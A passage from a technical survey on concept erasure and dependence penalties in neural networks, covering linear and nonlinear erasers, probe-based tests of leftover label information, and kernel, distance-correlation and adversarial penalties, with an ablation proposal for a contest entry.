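The entrant added the squared-correlation penalty at the same time as the adversary and three other changes, so the result doesn't show that the penalty caused the drop in linear AUC. Another entrant trained a network to hide the country label using only a linear adversary, and reported a linear AUC of 0.519 and a nonlinear AUC of 0.974. The adversary alone may therefore account for most of the drop in the sphere and helix networks too.

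The experiment also can't show that a correlation penalty causes a network to develop a nonlinear code. The entrant chose the shapes, and separate losses forced the reserved units to follow them. The radius already predicted the label almost perfectly before the penalty was added. With the penalty and the adversary in place, the network only had to drop its linear copy and use the nonlinear code that other losses had already produced.

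The results also don't establish that the other 61 units were free of information about the label. The entry reports an AUC for them but no nonlinear probe, and both adversaries were linear, so the units could plausibly hold a nonlinear copy of the label. A third entrant reserved 8 of the 64 units for a different code and found that early versions of the network also kept nonlinear copies of the label in the remaining 56. After further adversarial training to remove those copies, a small neural network could still predict the label from the 56 units with a score of 0.666. On all 64 units of the same classifier, a linear probe scored 0.636 and a quadratic probe scored about 0.99.

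An ablation, which removes one component at a time and keeps the rest fixed, would isolate the penalty's effect. Comparing four versions of the fourth stage, all with the same shape losses and training of the later layers, would be enough for a first answer.

| Linear adversary | Squared-correlation penalty | Available result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | None under the same conditions |
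| Yes | Yes | Linear AUC 0.5743 (sphere), 0.6710 (helix) |

The stage just before the penalty can't be used as the version with neither adversary nor penalty, because it also lacked the losses that made the later layers use the reserved units. Once those layers use the reserved units, a linear copy elsewhere is less necessary for the task, so the copy's strength could change even without an adversary or penalty.

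Comparing the two versions without an adversary would show what the penalty does alone. If it lowered every single-unit correlation but left the linear probe's AUC high, the label would still be recoverable from weighted sums of units. Comparing the two versions with an adversary would test the entrant's reason for adding the penalty, which is that it catches narrow channels the adversary misses. If it does, the largest single-unit correlation on held-out texts should be clearly lower with the penalty than without it. The entry includes no single-unit correlations from any stage, so it's unclear whether the adversary missed any such channel.

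Each version would need to be trained from several random starting points, because a difference of a few hundredths in AUC could otherwise be chance. The comparison should also cover several penalty weights and use networks that perform similarly on the other seven questions, since damage to the whole layer would also lower the linear AUC. Linear and nonlinear probes on the 61 units would then show whether the penalty removed information there or only changed its form.

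Two more networks, one trained with the penalty and one without, would test whether a correlation penalty produces a nonlinear code by itself. Neither would have reserved units, shape losses or an adversary. Both would still need to encode the label in some form to answer the country question. If the penalty were strong enough to bring the linear probe close to chance while the network still answered correctly, the network would have to have learned a nonlinear code that wasn't built in.

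## What probes recover after a concept has been erased

Adversarial training can leave information in a network's activations even when the adversary fails to recover it during training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained text classifiers against an adversary and found that new classifiers could still recover demographic attributes from the activations. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) cite this result in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* as evidence that adversarial training doesn't guarantee removal.

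One likely reason is that the adversary trains while the activations keep changing, so it may classify the final activations poorly. A probe trained from scratch on frozen activations avoids this problem. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, therefore train a new nonlinear probe after each removal, following the 2018 procedure.

### Editing a finished layer

Much of the evidence on leftover information comes from concept erasure. Researchers record one activation vector per text from a trained language model, fit an eraser to labelled examples and apply it to every vector. They then train a new probe to predict the label from the edited vectors. This procedure leaves the model's weights fixed, whereas training with a squared-correlation penalty changes the weights of the penalised layer and all earlier layers, and the later layers adapt to the result.

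An eraser that works on the activations alone can't add information about the label, so anything a nonlinear probe finds afterwards was already there. Training with a penalty, however, can change what the network computes. The network may stop computing a label that the task doesn't require, which may leave less to recover than erasure would, or it may encode a label that the task does require in a nonlinear form that ordinary training would not have produced. How much a probe recovers after erasure therefore doesn't predict how much it would recover from a penalised network.

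Zero covariance still means the same thing whether erasure or a penalty produced it, because the theorem in *LEACE* depends only on the class averages, not on how they became equal. If a nonlinear probe can read a label from real activations with equal class averages, a correlation penalty of zero can't rule out the same kind of leak.

*LEACE* also proposes building linear erasure into training, but leaves open whether optimisers could "circumvent" the constraint "by encoding protected attributes in completely nonlinear ways". One of the BlueDot networks suggests that they can. After it was trained against a linear adversary, nonlinear probes could still recover the country label, but linear probes could not. However, the network was still required to answer the country question, which strongly favoured keeping the label in some form.

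Retraining the layers or classifier that use the edited activations can also undo some of the benefit. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured how a linear classifier of professions treated women and men. The typical gap between the shares of women and men whose profession it recognised fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. This is possible because equal averages for women and men over all biographies don't guarantee equal averages within each profession. In a penalised network, the later layers adapt in this way throughout training.

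### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to three data sets and trained small neural networks to recover the label. The first consists of GloVe word vectors, with labels for words that lean male or female. The second is Bias in Bios, about 400,000 biographies labeled with the subject's gender and profession, which they ran through BERT. The third, DIAL, consists of tweets whose "race" label records whether the tweet is in African-American or Standard American English.

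| Activations | Label | Chance | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | Male or female leaning | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| BERT on biographies | Gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| DeepMoji encoder on tweets | Dialect | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

The perfect score on the word vectors is unsurprising, because the data set labels each vector by its position along a gender direction. The result for biographies is more informative. In *LEACE*, the same eraser reduced logistic regression, a linear probe, to chance on BERT's representations of biographies from the same collection, but a neural network still recovered gender almost perfectly.

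LEACE removes only one of BERT's 768 dimensions for a yes/no label. The class averages then coincide, but the spreads and correlations in the other 767 dimensions can still differ between women and men. A neural network can combine many such differences, much as a linear probe adds up weak correlations. The small gaps between linear and nonlinear probes in ordinary models are consistent with this, because when the linear probe scores near the ceiling, the nonlinear one has little room to do better, however much nonlinear information the layer holds.

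Avitan and colleagues ran a broader test on the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three labels: gender in the biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After LEACE, a new neural network with 128 hidden units beat the majority baseline (always giving the more common answer) in 34 of 39 combinations of model and label.

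They then also removed the two directions in which the variance differed most between the classes. Finally, they applied their own nonlinear eraser. The table gives the probe's average accuracy over the 13 models.

| Label | Majority baseline | After LEACE | Two variance directions also removed | After the full nonlinear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
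| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |

Ordinary language models seem to use a simple nonlinear code for sycophancy. In Mistral-7B, the probe recovered sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE, but its accuracy fell to the 55.1% baseline after the two variance directions were also removed. Accuracy fell to the baseline in 12 of the 13 models. The information left after LEACE was therefore probably mostly in how far activations spread along one or two directions, as in the magnitude code. More information about gender and safety remained after both removals, so their nonlinear signal involved more directions or more complicated differences.

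How well linear erasure removes sycophancy depends on the eraser, although Avitan and colleagues write that linear erasure already solves it. In their Mistral-7B results, probes scored 0.3 percentage points above the baseline after INLP and 37 points above it after LEACE. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses, so it removes many more directions than LEACE and any variance differences along them.

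Probe accuracies after LEACE may understate how much information remained. Probes recovered gender from biographies with 98.6% accuracy in Saillenfest and Lemberger's study, which had about 260,000 biographies for training, but averaged 74.3% in Avitan and colleagues' study, which had 7,200 texts per setting. The models also differed. On Gemma-3-12B, the gender probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the baseline, but removing the two further directions raised its accuracy to 60.6%. Removing directions can't create information, so the probe must have missed some that remained after LEACE.

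Linear erasure sometimes seems to be enough. In the three Qwen2.5 models, the probe found no sycophancy signal after LEACE. Images also leaked less than text on average. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 facial attributes from the image vectors of the vision model CLIP. After LEACE, the nonlinear probe averaged 6.4 percentage points above the baseline, and was within half a point of it for 16 attributes. But these tests used only 1,200 training images and 300 test images per attribute. For a rare attribute such as baldness, always answering "no" is already so accurate that a leak can barely raise accuracy.

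### How nonlinear erasers work

A kernel eraser replaces the activations with a large set of nonlinear functions of them, then linearly erases the concept from those functions. For example, if the functions were all the squares and pairwise products of the activations, the erasure would remove the codes that a quadratic probe can read. The kernel determines which functions the eraser covers, and *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted with one kernel generalise poorly to others.

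Obliviator, a more recent kernel method by Akbari and colleagues, repeats this step several times. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models, allowing accuracy on professions to fall by at most 5 percentage points, and found that it didn't reduce accuracy on gender to the baseline in any of them. Their tables are inconsistent about how often Obliviator stayed within such limits, so the comparison with their own method is uncertain.

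Density matching compares the whole distribution of activations in the two classes. Saillenfest and Lemberger use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It scores the similarity of two activation vectors as

$$k(h,h')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If $K_{11}$ is the average similarity of two random positive examples, $K_{00}$ that of two negatives, and $K_{10}$ that of one of each, then

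$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=K_{11}+K_{00}-2K_{10}.$$

In the magnitude code, positives lie at 0 and negatives at 1 or −1. With $\sigma=1$, the average kernel value is 1 among positives, 0.57 among negatives and 0.61 between the two groups. This gives an MMD² of about 0.35, even though the covariance is zero. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The eraser LEOPARD searches for a projection onto fewer dimensions that makes the MMD small. The number of dimensions kept sets the balance between removing the label and preserving other information. Erasure isn't guaranteed for a particular data set, because LEOPARD minimises an estimate of the MMD from a finite batch, and that estimate may not reach zero. It can even leave a linear signal behind. With 125 of GloVe's 300 dimensions left, a neural network recovered gender with 65.6% accuracy. Applying LEACE before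 LEOPARD reduced this to 51.8%. The combined method preserved much of the words' meaning, as the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

A third approach trains a probe and edits the activations against it. In each round, MANCE computes how a small change to a text's activations would alter the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby, unedited activations vary, then shifts the text's activations by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds, because each edit may expose a signal that the previous probe didn't use.

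Avitan and colleagues restrict the directions to protect other information in the activations. A version without the restriction left 6 to 10 percentage points of leakage on average, and often damaged other labels beyond the set limits. When erasing gender, the full method, after LEACE and the removal of the two variance directions, lowered accuracy on professions by an average of 1.4 points. The loss was larger for closely related labels. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 1 point on five other facial attributes, the method stayed within that limit for 39 of 40 erased attributes if the other five were weakly correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 if they were strongly correlated.

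The paper describes its results as measurements, not guarantees, and two choices may make them look better than they are. The researchers picked the reported round by its leakage score on the test texts, which favours rounds that scored low by chance. The test probe was also weaker than the probe that guided the edits, with 128 hidden units instead of 512 and 200 training steps instead of 800.

The fourth approach trains a new representation to be independent of the label. Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder in which the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from $z$ and the label $c$. The loss is

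$$\lVert x-d(z,c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,c),$$

averaged over the texts. HSIC is a kernel measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only under independence. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The first term rewards the code for keeping everything else.

The biographies allow a rough comparison of how much other information is lost when gender is erased. The table gives the accuracy of nonlinear gender probes and of profession classifiers trained on the same edited BERT vectors. Always guessing the most common profession scores 33.5%. The last two rows come from Simai and colleagues and the rest from Saillenfest and Lemberger, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little.

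| Eraser | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

FaRM and KRaM are earlier erasers that train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each class. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that such networks learn functions that are nearly non-invertible but still invertible. An invertible function removes no information, since a strong enough probe could reverse it. LEOPARD's projection discards dimensions, but it also removes useful information. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM did better than LEACE and LEOPARD combined. Both brought the dialect probe's accuracy to 53.7%,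 with a sentiment accuracy of 73.9%. LEACE and LEOPARD together kept only 15 of 300 dimensions and reached 57.2% on dialect and 70.2% on sentiment.

The useful information that an eraser destroys depends partly on how the layer combines it with the unwanted label. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this by erasing one concept with LEACE and checking how much the other suffers. If $m_j$ is the improvement of a probe for concept $j$ over a constant guess, the interference from erasing concept $i$ is

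$$r_{i\to j}=1-\frac{m_j\text{ after erasing }i}{m_j\text{ before}}.$$

If a profession probe improves on a constant guess by 0.4 before gender is erased and by 0.1 afterwards, it has lost three quarters of its improvement, so the interference is 0.75. Pont and Garth train a transformation of the activations that reduces interference, then apply an existing eraser. On average, this raised accuracy in the worst-served group by 21.89 points at a similar level of leakage. Their interference scores come from linear probes, so two concepts with low interference may still be related nonlinearly.

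### Is a general nonlinear eraser possible?

Replacing every activation vector with the same constant removes every label, along with all other information. Removing one label while keeping the rest is harder. *LEACE* conjectures that this is intractable against nonlinear probes in general, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail, because erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. For example, a layer could in principle hold the label in encrypted form, and no efficient method could then find it without the key.

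A label can also be hard to detect without encryption. Suppose 20 of the 64 units each take the values 1 and −1 at random, and the label is the product of all 20. Any 19 of these units together carry no information about the label. A small neural network trained on a few thousand texts would be very unlikely to learn the rule, so an eraser that relies on such a network would have nothing to correct. MMD and HSIC would be zero only under independence, but their estimates from a normal-sized sample would be hard to tell from chance.

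Simai and colleagues nevertheless offer a theorem on perfect nonlinear erasure. They assume that each activation vector $X$ arises from the label $C$ and a second factor $U$, which is independent of $C$ and contains everything worth keeping, and that both $U$ and $C$ can be recovered from $X$. If the code $Z$ is independent of $C$ and the decoder reconstructs $X$ perfectly, then $Z$ retains as much information about $X$ as any code independent of $C$ can.

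The proof is short when all quantities are discrete. Write $H$ for entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, and $I(X;Z)$ for the information that $Z$ carries about $X$. Then

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)=H(Z\mid C)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C).$$

The first and third steps hold because the encoder computes $Z$ from $X$, so $X$ determines $Z$. The second holds because $Z$ is independent of $C$. The data determine $H(X\mid C)$, so the value is largest when perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero.

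This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about how difficult it is to find a code that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the code is independent of the label, which already rules out recovery of the label by any probe, and the proof adds a result about preserving other information. Simai and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to codes that meet the conditions and doesn't ensure that training will find one.

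Their experiments also did not achieve independence. At the settings they highlight, probes recovered gender with about 56% accuracy from BERT, 58% from GPT-2, 57% from DeepSeek-LLM-7B and 63% from LLaMA-3.2-1B, compared with a majority baseline of about 54%. The second factor is an idealisation here, because profession is related to gender and so can't belong to a factor fully independent of it.

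The conjecture concerns the worst case, and real activations may be easier. Two variance directions accounted for nearly all the sycophancy signal that LEACE left behind. A penalised network is harder than an ordinary one because training may favour codes that the penalty can't detect. But the network can use only codes that its own later layers can decode. If no probe as powerful as those layers can read a code, the network can't use it either, although a stronger probe might still read it.

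### How to test whether a label is gone

A sound test needs three separate sets of texts: one to train the network or fit the eraser, one to train the probes, and one to score them. An eraser such as LEACE makes the class averages equal only on its own training texts, so a linear signal can remain in new ones. With 4,000 units that have independent noise and an eraser fitted on 7,200 texts, a linear probe could still reach an AUC of about 0.85 on new texts. A probe trained on the eraser's own texts can't learn to use this signal because it is absent there.

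The probes should include a linear one, a quadratic one and neural networks of several sizes. A probe with the same structure as the network's remaining layers is also useful. *LEACE* notes that probes must be expressive enough relative to the model before their failure to predict a label shows that the model can't use it. In the 64-unit classifier, the fourth and fifth layers process the third layer's output, so the matching probe is a two-layer network of the same width, trained from scratch to predict the country label.

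AUC is a better score than accuracy here because a probe that gives every text the same answer could still rank texts correctly. Several probes in the tests by Avitan and colleagues matched the majority baseline to three decimal places, as such a probe would. With 2,400 test texts, half of them positive, the AUC of an uninformative probe should fall between about 0.48 and 0.52 in 19 tests out of 20. Training the probe from several random starting points and plotting AUC against the number of training texts help to show whether a low score comes from the activations or from an undertrained probe. If AUC is still rising at the largest sample, the test has not yet found the highest AUC the probe can reach.

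Two controls address the capacity of the probe. The shuffled-label check shows how much of its score could come from memorisation. To test whether the probe is too weak to find a real signal, researchers can write an arbitrary label into two units of the layer, as an exclusive-or or a ring code, and check whether the probe finds it with the same amount of data. If it can't, its failure on the country label is only weak evidence that the country information is gone.

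To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers remove that information, run the rest of the model and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. *LEACE* did this for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in every layer of several language models. It edited the layers in order, from first to last, because each edit changes what later layers compute. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

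The choice of eraser can change the conclusion. An older linear method, SAL, raised the same loss to 3.24, presumably because it also damaged other information. When *LEACE* erased parts of speech from single layers of BERT, it removed 17 dimensions and the effect was greatest in layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions, and its effect was greatest in layer 6. Linear probes for parts of speech do best in layers before layer 11, so a high probe score is a poor guide to where the model relies on the information.

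Testing whether a model relies on a nonlinear encoding requires a nonlinear edit that returns a vector of the original size. MANCE does this, but Obliviator can change the number of dimensions, and then its output can't go back into the model. Simai and colleagues decode the same code $z$ with two different label values and add the difference to the original activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.163 to 0.074. A method that only matches the classes' averages and covariances reached 0.078 with slightly less fluent text, so the experiment doesn't show that the model relied on an encoding more complicated than differences in those statistics.

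In a penalised classifier, the edit should change the nonlinear code while keeping each unit's class averages equal, much as the BlueDot solver did by moving texts towards and away from a centre. If the network isn't supposed to use the label, the edit should affect the task no more than a random edit of the same size.

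## Penalties designed to catch nonlinear dependence

A training loss can replace the squared correlation with a measure of general dependence. With unlimited data, such a measure is zero only if the activations and the label are independent, so ring, magnitude and exclusive-or codes all raise it. Researchers compute these measures from distances between examples, from kernels, or with a second network trained to detect the dependence.

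### Distance correlation

Distance correlation compares pairs of texts. If the activations carry information about the label, the distance between two activation vectors is related to the distance between the two labels. Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, used it as a training penalty in particle physics. It starts from the distance covariance,

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(h,c)=\mathbb E\big[|h-h'|\,|c-c'|\big]+\mathbb E|h-h'|\;\mathbb E|c-c'|-2\,\mathbb E\big[|h-h'|\,|c-c''|\big],$$

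where $(h,c)$, $(h',c')$ and $(h'',c'')$ belong to three texts drawn independently and $|\cdot|$ is ordinary straight-line distance. Dividing by $\mathrm{dCov}(h,h)\,\mathrm{dCov}(c,c)$ gives the squared distance correlation, dcor², which lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling all the activations together doesn't change it.

Distance covariance can also be written using characteristic functions, which shows why zero means independence. The characteristic function of $h$ is the average of $e^{i s\cdot h}$ as a function of $s$, and it completely determines the distribution of $h$. If the activations $h$ and the label $c$ have finite averages, their distance covariance is a weighted sum of squared differences between their joint characteristic function and the product of their separate ones. The weights are all positive, so the sum is zero only if the two functions agree everywhere, which means $h$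 and $c$ are independent.

To compute the measure for a batch of $n$ texts, the software fills one $n\times n$ table with the distances between activation vectors and another with the distances between labels. It subtracts from each entry its row and column averages and adds the table's overall average. It then multiplies matching entries and averages the products. Doubling the batch size quadruples the computation. A batch of 256 gives tables of 65,536 entries, and a batch of 2,048 gives about 4.2 million, which a modern graphics processor can handle.

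For a yes/no label, the formula reduces to three average distances: $D_{11}$ between two positive examples, $D_{00}$ between two negatives, and $D_{10}$ between one of each. Then

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2=2p^2(1-p)^2\,(2D_{10}-D_{11}-D_{00}).$$

In the magnitude code, positives lie at 0 and negatives at 1 or −1, so $D_{11}=0$, $D_{00}=1$ and $D_{10}=1$. With balanced classes, the distance covariance is 0.125 and dcor² is about 0.45, although the ordinary covariance is zero.

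Small batches inflate the measured dcor². For two independent normal quantities, its expected value is about 0.05 in batches of 64 and 0.0016 in batches of 2,048. Kasieczka and Shih chose batches of 2,048 because the penalty was more numerically stable at that size, and they found no practical benefit from an unbiased estimate.

### HSIC and its linear special case

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, has the same structure but uses similarities instead of distances. A kernel $k(h,h')$ scores the similarity of two activation vectors, and a kernel $\ell(c,c')$ scores the similarity of two labels. With the kernels in place of the distances, the formula for the distance covariance becomes the formula for HSIC. The batch version is

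$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij},$$

where $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the two tables of similarities after the same subtraction of row and column averages. The work again grows with the square of the batch size.

With linear kernels, $k(h,h')=h\cdot h'$ and $\ell(c,c')=cc'$, HSIC is a familiar quantity. Let $a_i$ be the centred activation vector of text $i$ and $b_i$ its centred label. The entries of the tables are then $a_i\cdot a_j$ and $b_ib_j$, and

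$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot a_j)\,b_ib_j=\left|\frac1n\sum_i b_i a_i\right|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,c)^2.$$

HSIC with linear kernels is therefore the squared norm of the cross-covariance. If the software first rescales every unit and the label to a standard deviation of 1, HSIC equals the summed squared-correlation penalty. That penalty misses nonlinear dependence because a linear kernel responds only to averages.

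*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions under which zero HSIC means independence. The product of the two kernels must be characteristic, meaning that different distributions always have different average kernel profiles. The averages of $k(h,h)$ and $\ell(c,c)$ must also be finite. Gaussian kernels meet both conditions. For a yes/no label, only the activations need a Gaussian kernel, because HSIC with a linear label kernel equals $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the squared maximum mean discrepancy that LEOPARD minimises when it erases a concept after training.

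The width $\sigma$ of the Gaussian kernel matters. For a balanced exclusive-or code with units at 1 and −1, the squared discrepancy is

$$\left(1-e^{-2/\sigma^2}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.75 for a width of 1 but only 0.0004 for a width of 10. Shrinking the activations tenfold has the same effect as widening the kernel tenfold, so a network can lower an HSIC penalty of fixed width without removing any information. A covariance penalty has the same weakness. Setting the width from the typical distance in each batch prevents this. A very narrow kernel has a different problem, because it treats every vector as similar only to itself, and the batch estimate is then mostly noise.

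Zhang and colleagues reject HSIC for training deep networks on large data sets because the computation it requires grows with the batch size. This objection is weak for one layer and one label, because the computation depends on the size of the batch, not the whole data set. Kasieczka and Shih trained networks with distance correlation, which requires computation that grows in the same way. The objection is stronger for the problem Zhang and colleagues were solving, removing dependence between every pair of units, because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and each would need its own comparison.

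### One measure for the whole layer

A nonlinear measure that replaces squared correlation has to be applied to the whole activation vector, because even a perfect measure of dependence gives zero for each individual unit of the exclusive-or code. The table shows dcor² for the three simple codes with balanced classes.

| Code | Covariance of each unit | dcor² of each unit | dcor² of the whole code |
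|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Magnitude | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Distance correlation and HSIC accept vectors of any length, but other activity in the layer can mask the code. Suppose the exclusive-or code occupies two of the 64 units and the other 62 produce independent normal noise with the same variance. The distances between activation vectors then depend mostly on the noise, and dcor² for the layer falls from 0.28 to about 0.001. In a batch of 2,048, an unbiased estimate varies by about 0.0007 by chance, so the code is barely detectable from one batch. A value of zero still means independence, but a value near zero doesn't mean the label is hard to recover, since a network could easily recover it from those two units.

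Distance correlation also gives little weight to directions in which the layer hardly varies. In the earlier example of two units with a shared background, $z+0.1y$ and $z-0.1y$, the difference between the units determines the label exactly, but dcor² is only about 0.03. *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation* (2022) describes an affine-invariant version, which uses the covariance matrix to rescale the data so that they vary equally in all directions. In this example, the rescaling raises dcor² to nearly 0.8. But in a layer with many almost redundant units, it also amplifies noise, and estimating the covariance matrix requires a large batch.

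### Random nonlinear features

A covariance penalty can approximate a kernel penalty if it uses nonlinear functions of the activations instead of the activations themselves. For the Gaussian kernel of width 1, suitable functions are random cosine waves,

$$u(h)=\sqrt2\,\cos(\omega\cdot h+\phi),$$

where each component of $\omega$ comes from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ is a random angle. Averaged over these random choices, the product of the function's values for two texts is

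$$\mathbb E\big[u(h)\,u(h')\big]=\mathbb E\cos\big(\omega\cdot(h-h')\big)=e^{-|h-h'|^2/2},$$

which is the Gaussian kernel. The average squared covariance between many such functions and the label therefore approximates HSIC. The cost grows in proportion to the batch size, because the software never compares pairs of texts.

The exclusive-or code shows how a random function finds a dependence that the raw units don't reveal. With $y=h_1h_2$, the covariance is

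$$\mathrm{Cov}(u(h),y)=-\sqrt2\,\cos\phi\,\sin\omega_1\,\sin\omega_2.$$

This covariance is almost never zero if the function uses both units, but it is zero if the function uses only one, because then $\omega_1$ or $\omega_2$ is zero. The functions must therefore mix units, for the same reason that a distance or kernel measure needs the whole vector.

Zero covariance between the label and each of a finite set of random functions of the activations does not guarantee independence, because some other function of the activations may still depend on the label. If training used the same few functions throughout, the network could learn to encode the label in a way those functions miss. Drawing new functions for every batch makes this harder.

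StableNet, the method of Zhang and colleagues, measures the dependence between each pair of units by computing the covariances between a few random functions of one and a few of the other. Zhang and colleagues write that five functions per unit were enough in practice. StableNet reduces the dependence by changing how much each training image counts, rather than by penalising the network. The aim is to stop a classifier from relying on accidental cues, such as water that appears in most pictures of dogs, without needing labels for those cues.

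### An adversary scored by correlation

BR-Net, which Adeli and colleagues tested on brain scans of people with and without HIV, detects nonlinear dependence with an ordinary Pearson correlation because it applies the correlation to an adversary's output instead of to raw units. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to raise the squared correlation between its output and the label, and adjusts the main network's weights to lower it.

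Suppose the adversary could compute any function $\varphi(h)$. Let $m(h)=\mathbb E[c\mid h]$ be the average label among texts with activation vector $h$. The law of total expectation gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(c,\varphi(h)\big)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(m(h),\varphi(h)\big).$$

One of the functions available to the adversary is $m$ itself, and for that choice the covariance is the variance of $m(h)$. If the covariance is zero for every possible adversary, then this variance is zero too, so the average label is the same whatever the activations are. The converse also holds, because a constant has zero covariance with everything. Adeli and colleagues prove this result and call the condition mean independence. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality adds the value that a perfect adversary would reach:

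$$\max_\varphi\,\mathrm{corr}^2\big(c,\varphi(h)\big)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(m(h)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}.$$

For a yes/no label, $m(h)$ is the probability that the label is 1 given the activations. If that probability is the same for all activations, the activations and the label are independent. With a continuous label such as age, $m(h)$ can be constant even when the activations depend on the label. Suppose a unit fires for people aged 20 and 80, in equal numbers, and stays silent for people aged 50. The average age is 50 whether or not the unit fires, so no adversary can achieve a nonzero correlation with age, but its activation still identifies the people aged 50.

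The same example contradicts another claim by Adeli and colleagues, that mean independence makes a binary prediction fully independent of the protected variable. A classifier could answer "yes" at ages 20 and 80 and "no" at age 50. The average age would be the same for both answers, but age would completely determine the answer. The claim holds when the protected variable is also binary.

Maximal correlation closes this gap. It is the highest correlation between any function of the activations and any function of the label, and it is zero only when the two are independent. In the age example, the squared distance from age 50 correlates perfectly with the unit. Transforming a yes/no label adds nothing, because any function of a two-valued label is linear in that label. The squared correlation that the best BR-Net adversary achieves is therefore already the squared maximal correlation, which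 equals 1 for the exclusive-or, magnitude and ring codes. The fairness study that predicted crime rates in communities used a penalty of this kind.

*Metadata-guided feature disentanglement for functional genomics* applies the adversarial loss to two groups of features, one biological and one technical. Two networks each try to predict one group from the other, and the loss squares the correlation between each feature and its prediction. The paper argues that, unlike a cross-covariance penalty, this ensures independence in a general sense, limited only by the capacity of the predictors. But even perfect predictors would not ensure independence for continuous features. Suppose the two groups were the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a random point on a circle centered at the origin. The coordinates would be strongly dependent, but each would average zero whatever the other's value, so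 no prediction would correlate with the true value.

In practice the adversary is a finite network, so the guarantee covers only the functions it can compute and learns. A linear adversary can score no higher than the squared multiple correlation $R^2$ of the best weighted sum, which is zero on all three simple codes. A flexible adversary also misses dependence if it learns more slowly than the main network changes its code.

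### What BR-Net and CF-Net removed

Adeli and colleagues first tested BR-Net on 1,024 artificial images with the same brightness ranges that Lu and colleagues used. Ordinary networks reached a training accuracy of nearly 95%, while BR-Net and two other corrected networks reached about 90%. The paper gives 90% as the maximum accuracy from the legitimate cue alone, but with these brightness ranges the maximum is 83.3%. The corrected networks must therefore have either used some of the forbidden cue or partly memorised the images.

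On the HIV scans, BR-Net reduced the dependence on age without losing accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups, was 74.2%, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network. With an adversary trained with squared error instead of squared correlation, accuracy was 64.8% and dcor² was 0.22, about the same as without correction.

A third test used 1,253 photographs of faces. The task was to classify gender, and the protected variable was skin shade on a six-point scale. The table gives balanced accuracy and the dcor² between the features and skin shade for two standard image networks. The output correlation penalty follows Zafar and colleagues. The mutual information method uses an adversary to remove dependence of any form.

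| Method | VGG16: accuracy | VGG16: dcor² | ResNet50: accuracy | ResNet50: dcor² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 94.1% | 0.17 | 90.7% | 0.29 |
| Output correlation penalty | 94.3% | 0.19 | 94.2% | 0.29 |
| Mutual information method | 95.8% | 0.32 | 91.4% | 0.18 |
| BR-Net | 96.3% | 0.12 | 94.1% | 0.23 |

BR-Net left less dependence than the output penalty in both networks, but much remained. The mutual information method aims at full independence, yet it left the most dependence in VGG16, so a stronger target does not guarantee a better result. The output penalty is linear and also acts on the classifier's output instead of its features, so the comparison with it can't show which difference mattered.

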